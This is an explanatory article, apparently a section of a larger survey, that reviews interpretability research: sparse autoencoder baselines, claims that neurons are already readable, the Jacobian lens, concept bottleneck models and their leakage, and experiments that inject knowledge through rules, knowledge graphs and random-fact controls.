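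However, this baseline is less random than it sounds, because it can still learn a good deal. The states have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, enough to raise its similarity to a chosen target from 0.02 to about 0.6. The two stricter baselines explained only 58% and 60% of the variation. In the editing test, they scored up to about 0.63, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained autoencoder.

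Those stricter baselines did best when the task was to detect a concept, such as a text's language or topic, from a single feature. Accuracy was 70% with random output directions, the same as for the trained autoencoder at that setting, and 65% with random input vectors. Guessing would give 50%. The test picks the best feature for each concept, and among tens of thousands of features some will match a concept by chance. A feature that detects a concept well is therefore poor evidence that the autoencoder has found a concept the model uses.

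Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. They suggest using the baselines as a minimum standard, since a new design that clearly beats them would give stronger evidence that it had found something real.

The results support a more general objection to searching for concepts after training. Many sets of directions can rebuild the same states about equally well, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the network computes with the set a person finds easiest to name. An autoencoder that explains 85% of the variation also misses 15%, which the network may use. A unit in a strict bottleneck does at least lie on the path to the output, but it may not represent the concept it is named after, as leakage and the swapped pedestrian and red-light units show.

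### The claim that neurons are already readable

Sparse autoencoders would be less necessary if individual units, called neurons, had clear meanings. Nick Cammarata argues that most of them do in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of networks, and had helped establish the opposite view while at OpenAI.

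Some of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers had long cited it as an example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. Cammarata looked at the images again and saw that they shared a V shape. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

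He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. If this holds up, ordinary engineering choices can make a network much easier to interpret without anyone specifying which concepts it should use.

He reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights. Its neurons can take positive or negative values, and he counts each sign of a neuron as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks neurons that seem to mix concepts have usually spread from one meaning to a related one. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which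 doesn't contain "iy".

In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers the essay important but overstated, points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. It reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference. The network is the same, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser definition of "one meaning", or both.

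Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to the definition. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he found the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture, and he thinks several of the neurons in the essay still mix concepts. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how many weak activations he counts and on what qualifies as one thing.

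In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which seem unrelated until someone notices that they all come from Italy. That could be a real discovery, but a determined person can find something in common among almost any five things. The description can be tested by using it to predict the neuron's response to new inputs, such as Italian shoes and Spanish tiles.

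Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), takes this approach. The researchers evaluate descriptions partly by how well they predict a neuron's activity, and include baselines with random directions. They conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Cammarata is one of the five authors, so the paper isn't independent confirmation.

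Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, provide some support from outside Goodfire in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a language model's output, not only at what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention John, but its effect on the output is easy to understand.

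Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a network isn't automatically readable just because its individual neurons are. Nanda raised the same concern in the Hindustan Times article. He doubted that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless may play a different role in combination with others.

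Even readable neurons may not represent the concepts an engineer wants. Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. A person can understand that concept but would be unlikely to list it in advance. Cammarata also expects a broad concept such as "deception" to consist of many smaller parts. If he is right, someone looking for a single "deception" or "solid" unit may not find one, even in a network whose neurons are all readable.

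### Concepts that a language model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid the naming problem by starting from words. For every word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the direction that makes the model more likely to produce it, now or later in the text. If h is the state at a middle layer and h_final the state at the last one, they calculate

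J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

over many positions in 1,000 texts. J estimates how a small change in the middle affects the end. Multiplying a middle state by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts separates what the model is generally able to say from what it happens to say in one context.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In other examples, the words indicated that the model had detected a bug in some code or possible hidden instructions in search results.

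Anthropic also tested whether the model uses these representations. A researcher can swap the values along two word directions and leave the rest of the state unchanged. If the model uses the direction for "France" to answer questions about France, swapping it with the one for "Spain" should change its answers. Anthropic reports that such representations affect the model's performance, and that the model can use an active "France" representation for several purposes, such as recalling the capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented the model from using the representations, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost more complex abilities.

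This is better evidence than a successful probe that ordinary networks use concepts, because it connects a named direction to what the model does. But it covers only part of the model. Most features lie outside this set of directions, the lists are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers, and the basic method handles only concepts that correspond to a single vocabulary item. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. The method could miss a concept that affects the output without making the model more likely to mention it.

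### Turning found concepts into a bottleneck

Another option is to find concepts in a trained network and then build a new model that has to use them. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses a sparse autoencoder to extract features from CLIP, a model that matches images to phrases. It then names each feature after the phrase with the most similar vector and uses the features directly as the new model's bottleneck. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also starts from CLIP, but uses a multimodal model to propose the names and a language model to discard unpromising concepts.

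De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, extended the idea to other image networks. The team, from MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, starts with a trained classifier and extracts features with a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, they give GPT-4.1 ten images that activate the feature and ten that don't, and it proposes a name. GPT-4.1 then labels up to about 1,000 images for whether the named concept is present, and a new layer learns to predict these labels from the original network's representation. The researchers use this layer's outputs as the concept units instead of the features themselves, because each name is only a hypothesis about its feature. A linear layer then predicts the class from the concepts.

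In the paper, five concepts per prediction is an average, although Engineers Ireland reports that the method uses only five each time. For each class, De Santis and colleagues multiply every concept's value by its weight and ignore the sign. They then count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 4, 3, 1.5, 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the total is 10 and the first four reach 9.5, so the count is four. They average this count over all images and classes, including the classes the model rejects, so the explanation of a particular answer may involve more than five concepts.

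The table gives accuracy with this average set to five. LF-CBM and VLG-CBM are the automatic methods that Debole and colleagues also tested. For *Discover-then-Name*, the table shows the better of its two versions.

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no bottleneck | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
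| LF-CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| *Discover-then-Name* | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

The new method was the most accurate bottleneck on all three datasets, but it lost about three points of accuracy on birds, four on ImageNet and almost seven on skin lesions. *Discover-then-Name* is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it has to use CLIP, while the others use networks trained for the task.

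To test for leakage, De Santis and colleagues replaced the concept names with random phrases such as "bird pizza" before GPT-4.1 labelled the images. If accuracy depended on the concepts, the model should have done badly. The real names gave better results when each decision used an average of three to five concepts, but the random phrases did about as well with ten or more. Even at five, the models with random phrases did much better than chance.

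Nonsense concepts can work because each unit still computes some function of the original representation. If that representation has n numbers and the bottleneck has at least n independent linear units, a final layer connected to all of them can reconstruct every number, whatever the units are named. In practice, about n/2 units can be enough to preserve accuracy. The bird model has 278 concepts for 512 numbers, and the ImageNet model has 2,648 for 2,048, so both exceed n/2. Limiting how many concepts contribute to a decision makes reconstruction harder, but De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that it does not eliminate leakage.

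VLG-CBM had a more serious problem. The original version looks for each concept only in images of the classes assigned to that concept, so a unit can learn the class instead of the concept. With random phrases, it nearly matched the original bird network while using an average of 1.5 concepts. The table therefore gives results for a modified version that looks for each concept in all images, which took too much computation to run on ImageNet.

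The concept readings were fairly consistent with GPT-4.1's labels. On birds, a randomly chosen image with a concept scored higher than one without it 90% of the time, compared with 62% for the modified VLG-CBM, measured against its own labels. GPT-4.1's labels are less reliable. In a separate check using the same labelling procedure, its labels for the bird attributes matched human labels only 69% of the time, though the human labels contain many errors, so the true accuracy could be higher. Showing GPT-4.1 one image at a time instead of 25 raised the match to 74%, but would have raised the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

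The resulting model uses its concepts to compute the answer, as other bottleneck models do. In one example, it misclassified a skin lesion as a carcinoma because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. But the concepts explain the new model, not the original network, which may have classified the same image for other reasons. A hospital that wants explanations it can act on would have to use the new model and accept the lower accuracy.

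### When searching would be enough

Engineers would not need to build in concepts for everyday attributes if they could choose one, such as "red crown", and reliably find it in an ordinary trained network. The concept would have to pass the same tests as a built-in one, and random directions would have to fail them. Cammarata's results and the Jacobian lens make this more plausible than it seemed a few years ago, but neither starts from an arbitrary list of concepts and finds them all.

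The engineer would also need to find every copy of a concept to remove it or monitor it for safety. Suppose a network has two copies of "red crown" and uses whichever has the higher activation. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Building in a concept unit doesn't solve this by itself, because the rest of the network may hold a second copy. A strict bottleneck with pure units would solve it, but few of the designs tested so far come close to having one.

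Building a concept into a network ensures that the concept has a unit. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that most of the autoencoder features they examined in models that handle images and text were hard to interpret, hard to use for steering the model, or both. They recommend removing those features and adding units trained on concepts the user specifies. They see concept bottlenecks and autoencoders as complementary, since a bottleneck covers the concepts on its list and an autoencoder can discover others.

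Searching a trained network for a basic concept such as "object" comes too late to help the network learn, which is the main reason designers build such concepts in. A probe might find some information about solid objects even in the flat models that failed PLATO's solidity test, but finding it would not improve those models' predictions.

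## Knowledge injection: adding facts and rules instead of concepts

Knowledge injection gives a network statements, such as "birds have wings", rather than built-in concepts to compute with, such as "wings". A statement may be a rule written by an expert or a fact from a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as two things and the relation between them, such as "child, at location, classroom".

Some question-answering models directly use facts from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph of everyday facts. According to Lee and colleagues, some concept bottleneck models take only their list of concepts from the same graph.

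### Four places to put a statement

An engineer can add "birds have wings" to a language model's training text. The model then learns the statement as it learns everything else, by predicting words, and no particular part of the network holds it afterwards. In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn that further training on specialised text can be expensive and that the new knowledge may not fit well with what the model has already learned.

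The statement can also go into the loss. If a network gives a photograph a probability b of showing a bird and w of showing wings, and the engineer treats the two as independent, the probability that the photograph breaks the rule is b(1 − w). A suitable penalty is

−ln(1 − b(1 − w)).

With b at 0.9 and w at 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. Raising w to 0.3 lowers the penalty to 0.99, but lowering b to 0.8 reduces it almost as much, to 1.02. The rule alone doesn't show whether the network has missed the wings or mistaken something else for a bird.

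A third option is to supply the fact with the input. K-BERT, a language model from 2020, inserts related facts into the input sentence. ERNIE, from 2019, takes a knowledge graph's vectors for the people and things named in a sentence and combines them with the word vectors. Both depend on a separate program to match each name to the right entry in the graph.

Finally, the engineer can add a module that computes whether the statement holds. This changes the network's architecture, as many built-in concepts do.

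### KINS: turning a rule into part of the network

Magnini, Ciatto and Omicini (2022), in *KINS*, show how a module can represent a rule. Their method, Knowledge Injection via Network Structuring, replaces true and false with numbers from 0 to 1 and gives each logical operation an arithmetic counterpart:

| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| not A | 1 − A |
| A and B | the smaller of A and B |
| A or B | the larger of A and B |
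| A equals B | 1 − \|A − B\|, or 0 if this is negative |

In poker, a hand is a flush if all five cards have the same suit. With the suits numbered from 1 to 4 and S₁ to S₅ standing for the suits of the five cards, the rule is

flush if S₁ = S₂ and S₁ = S₃ and S₁ = S₄ and S₁ = S₅.

The conversion gives

flush = min(e₂, e₃, e₄, e₅), where eᵢ = max(0, 1 − |S₁ − Sᵢ|).

For five cards of suit 3, every eᵢ is 1, so the result is 1. If the fifth card has suit 1, then e₅ = max(0, 1 − 2) = 0, so the result is 0. The module has one unit for each comparison and another for the minimum. Its output joins those of the ordinary units, and training sets the weight that connects it to the answer, so the network can learn to give little weight to an unreliable rule.

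The flush module is both an injected rule and a built-in concept, because it gives "flush" its own unit. If the designer fixes the module's weights, the unit cannot leak, since it computes only the formula. But the formula needs the suits as inputs, so a network that starts from a photograph of the cards would first have to recognise the suits, and its suit units could have the usual faults of learned concepts.

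Magnini and colleagues tested KINS on 3,190 DNA sequences. The task was to classify the middle of each sequence as the start of a stretch that the cell cuts out of the gene's transcript, the end of such a stretch, or neither. The rules, supplied by experts, were poor classifiers on their own. They identified 38% of the ends and 4% of the starts, and classified 62% of all sequences correctly.

Over 30 repetitions, accuracy averaged 94.73% with the rules and 94.45% without them, a statistically significant but tiny difference. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points on ends and fell by 0.2 points on starts, where the rule rarely applies. This pattern suggests that the content of the rules mattered. However, the modules also added units to the network, and the experiment had no comparison modules with meaningless rules.

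### DASL: rules in the training objective

In *Deep Adaptive Semantic Logic (DASL)*, Sikka, Silberfarb and colleagues (2020) treat both training labels ("this photograph shows a 7") and rules ("only some things can ride") as statements. DASL joins all the statements with "and", builds a network that computes how true the combined statement is, and trains the network to make it as true as possible.

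DASL computes "and" by multiplying truth values instead of taking their minimum. With a minimum, only the least true statement affects the result, so training can improve only one statement at a time. A product depends on every statement but shrinks quickly as statements are added. A hundred statements with a truth value of 0.9 have a product of about 0.00003, and improving one hardly changes it. DASL therefore works with log-odds, ln(t / (1 − t)), and minimises −ln t, which turns the product into a sum. The hundred statements then have a loss of 100 × 0.105, or 10.5, and improving one reduces the loss by the same amount however many others there are.

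In the main experiment, a network had to name the relationship between two marked objects in a photograph, such as "on" or "riding". One rule allowed "riding" only if the subject can ride and the object can be ridden. Suppose the network scores "riding" at 0.6 and "on" at 0.5 for a lamp on a table. The rule multiplies the "riding" score by 0 and the "on" score by 1, so the answer becomes "on" without the network having to learn that lamps can't ride. Because the rule also applies when the network is in use, DASL, like KINS, changes the architecture.

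The table gives the percentage of true relationships that were among the network's 100 best guesses for an image. The test contained only combinations of objects and relationships that were absent from training.

| Network | 1% of data, no rules | 1% of data, rules | 5% of data, no rules | 5% of data, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image features only | 59.4 | 70.1 | 68.3 | 73.7 |
| Also object names and positions | 65.6 | 73.4 | 77.1 | 78.5 |

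The 10.7-point improvement in the first row overstates the effect of the rules, because DASL applies them using the correct names of the objects, which the network in that row does not otherwise receive. The second row is a fairer comparison because both versions have the names. The improvement there is 7.8 points with 1% of the data but only 1.4 points with 5%. Sutton would expect the advantage of built-in knowledge to shrink as data increases, though two amounts of data are not enough to establish a trend.

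DASL's most impressive results come from an artificial task with handwritten digits. A network trained on two labelled images of each digit was right 53.3% of the time. Sikka and colleagues then added unlabelled sets of three images in which the third digit is the last digit of the sum of the other two. Accuracy rose to 97.7%, compared with 98.1% for a network trained on 50,000 labelled images.

The few labels were still essential. A network that outputs 0 for every image satisfies the sum rule, and so does one that multiplies every digit by 3 and keeps the last digit of the result. These are reasoning shortcuts like those in neuro-symbolic models, and a single labelled 1 is enough to detect either.

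### A robot with a separate reasoner

Knowledge can also stay outside the network and determine what the network learns. In *Combining Commonsense Reasoning and Knowledge Acquisition to Guide Deep Learning in Robotics* (Sridharan and Mota, 2022), a simulated robot has to judge which toys are partly hidden and which stacks are unstable. The robot has a logic program with rules such as "a large object on a small one is unstable, unless there is evidence to the contrary".

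The robot first works out how the objects in an image are arranged, then applies the rules. If the rules give no answer or a wrong one during training, the program selects the relevant part of the image. For example, stability rules involve one object being above another, so the program selects a stack of objects and ignores a mug standing on its own. A convolutional network then trains only on the selected regions.

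The robot also learns new rules from the same regions. It fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the objects, and turns the most reliable branches into rules. For example, it can learn that an object on an irregular surface is unstable, and then stop trying to put a cube on a toy duck. In tests, this procedure recovered all the missing rules that have no exceptions, with 98% of its proposals correct, but only 62% of the rules that allow exceptions, with 78% correct. Rules that the robot neither uses nor learns again gradually lose strength until the program deletes them.

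Learned rules also help with planning. *Commonsense Reasoning and Knowledge Acquisition to Guide Deep Learning on Robots* (Mota and Sridharan) describes a robot that had to clear a box partly hidden behind other objects. The robot found as many as 90 plans when some rules were missing, many of them wrong, but with all the rules it found eight, all correct.

The guided network needed about 600 training images to reach 77% accuracy, compared with about 1,000 for the same type of network on its own. This does not show how much the rules contributed, because the unguided network received whole images and the guided one received cropped regions. Cropping every stack automatically, without a reasoner, might bring some of the same benefit. After training, the robot has no correct answers to check against, so it accepts any answer the rules produce, and the network never processes the images that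 the rules get wrong.

### Corrupting the knowledge after training

None of these three experiments compared real rules with meaningless ones. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison using facts instead of rules. They studied models that answer multiple-choice commonsense questions by combining a vector for the text with a vector computed from the relevant part of ConceptNet. After training each model on the real graph, they froze its weights, corrupted the entire graph and tested the model again.

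The table gives the accuracy of one of these models, MHGRN, on two sets of questions.

| Graph used in the test | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped between facts | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Facts linked to the wrong things | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| All but ten facts deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.5% | 67.7% |
| No graph, in training or in the test | 53.4% | 62.0% |

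On OpenBookQA, the model did almost as well with ten facts as with all of ConceptNet, so the individual facts cannot explain its six-point lead over the model without a graph. Accuracy was still 66.4% when the researchers replaced the graph's vector with zeros. But on CommonsenseQA, the simple corruptions removed the graph's entire benefit, so the model depended on the graph there.

The most surprising result came from the trained program, which learned by trial and error to replace relations with implausible ones that kept the model's answers correct. For example, it changed "print is the opposite of handwritten" to "print does not desire handwritten". On CommonsenseQA, the resulting nonsensical graph preserved just over half of the original graph's benefit.

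Raman and colleagues conclude that these models do not use knowledge graphs as people would. The model may still have used the graph, though. Since the program was rewarded for correct answers, it may have found relations that help the model by working as a code, regardless of what they mean, much as a leaking concept unit can carry information about the species.

Tests on a set of film ratings showed that RippleNet, a recommendation model, used its knowledge graph's information about which items were connected, but not about how they were connected. The model scored 97.5 on a standard measure of ranking, on which random ranking scores 50. Swapping the relations between facts did not change the score, but linking items to the wrong neighbours lowered it to 93.4. Without a graph, the model scored 91.3.

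The researchers also asked three people to rate the chains of facts that MHGRN had weighted most heavily when it answered correctly. The average relevance rating was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with the original graph. The raters agreed only slightly with one another, but the low scores are still a reason for caution about presenting such chains as explanations.

### Training with random facts

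Corrupting a graph after training shows whether a model depends on it, but not whether the knowledge made the model better. A model may learn to rely on the graph for questions it could have learned to answer from the text alone. Fu and colleagues tested for this by using random facts in both training and testing.

The researchers tested five injection methods on 12 datasets. In one version, the facts matched the people and things named in the text. In another, they drew facts at random from the same source and left everything else unchanged. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over five runs. The scores without injection come from earlier papers.

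| Method | Task | No injection | Matched facts | Random facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | Classifying named things | 73.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| LUKE | Answering questions about a text | 90.9 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| K-BERT | Finding medical terms | 92.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| KeBioLM | Finding names of diseases | 84.7 | 88.0 | 88.6 |

Matching the facts to the text made practically no difference. When the researchers replaced the facts with random numbers, ERNIE still scored 75.1.

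All four methods do better than the models without injection, but this doesn't mean that random facts are useful. ERNIE's original training already included matched facts, and LUKE builds on a different language model from the one in the "no injection" column. The experiment therefore tests only knowledge added during fine-tuning, the later training for a specific task. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that injection during the original training has had some success.

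They suggest that the knowledge graphs are too large and complicated for a network to interpret during fine-tuning, so the facts act as noise. A little noise can improve training by making the examples more varied. In support of this, they found that the difference between matched and random facts generally shrank as they added more facts per text.

Their remedy was to inject fewer facts. For Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, the network received only "Grumpy Cat, cat, animal" instead of everything in the graph. On FewRel, a test of recognising relations between things in a text, the F1 score was 87.3 with matched facts, 83.4 with random ones and 84.9 with none. Random facts now lowered the score, as one would expect if the network was using the facts it received. On a second dataset, the gap between matched and random facts was 5.5 points, but the runs with random facts varied too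 much for this to be reliable. On a third, it was only 0.4 points. The facts that helped on FewRel give a thing's category, so they are closer to concept labels than to rules.

A small trial with ChatGPT had a similar result. Accuracy was 88% without added facts, 88% with ordinary facts from the graph, and 92% with the short descriptions. The trial did not include random descriptions, so the four-point gain may not come from the content of the short ones.

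Both sets of experiments mostly used BERT and related language models from 2018 to 2021. These models had to learn during fine-tuning what to do with an added fact, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a current language model uses a fact in its prompt. The controls do not depend on the type of model, so a developer could run them on a current one by comparing its answers when it is given matched facts, random facts of the same length, and no facts.

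### Comparing the two approaches

| | Built-in concept | Injected knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer adds | A place for a category, such as a "wings" unit | A statement about categories, such as "birds have wings" |
| What stays fixed in training | The place and, where there are labels, the intended meaning | The wording of the fact or rule, but usually not how much the network relies on it |
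| How to update it | Collect new labels and retrain | Edit the statement, then retrain if it went into the training text or the loss |
| How it fails | The unit detects something else or leaks | The statement is wrong, or the network ignores it or uses it as an arbitrary signal |
| Which control tests it | Random concepts, and interventions on the unit | Random or corrupted statements |

De Santis and colleagues applied a similar control to a bottleneck, using nonsense concepts such as "bird pizza". Their test was less drastic than the random-facts test because GPT-4.1 still processed each image before labelling it, so the labels could carry information about the image.

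A closer equivalent would be to give every training image the concept labels of another image chosen at random. If 30% of the birds have red crowns, the unit for red crowns could then do no better than output 0.3 for every photograph. In a strict bottleneck, the last layer would receive the same values for every bird, so accuracy on new photographs should fall to the level of guessing. Any accuracy above that would have to come from leakage. A model with injected facts should fall only to the level of the same model without them, since it can still read the text. A bottleneck with a side channel would behave more like this model, because the side channel still carries information about the image.

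Neither test would reveal that two concepts had swapped names, because the answers can still be correct, as they were with the pedestrian and red-light units.
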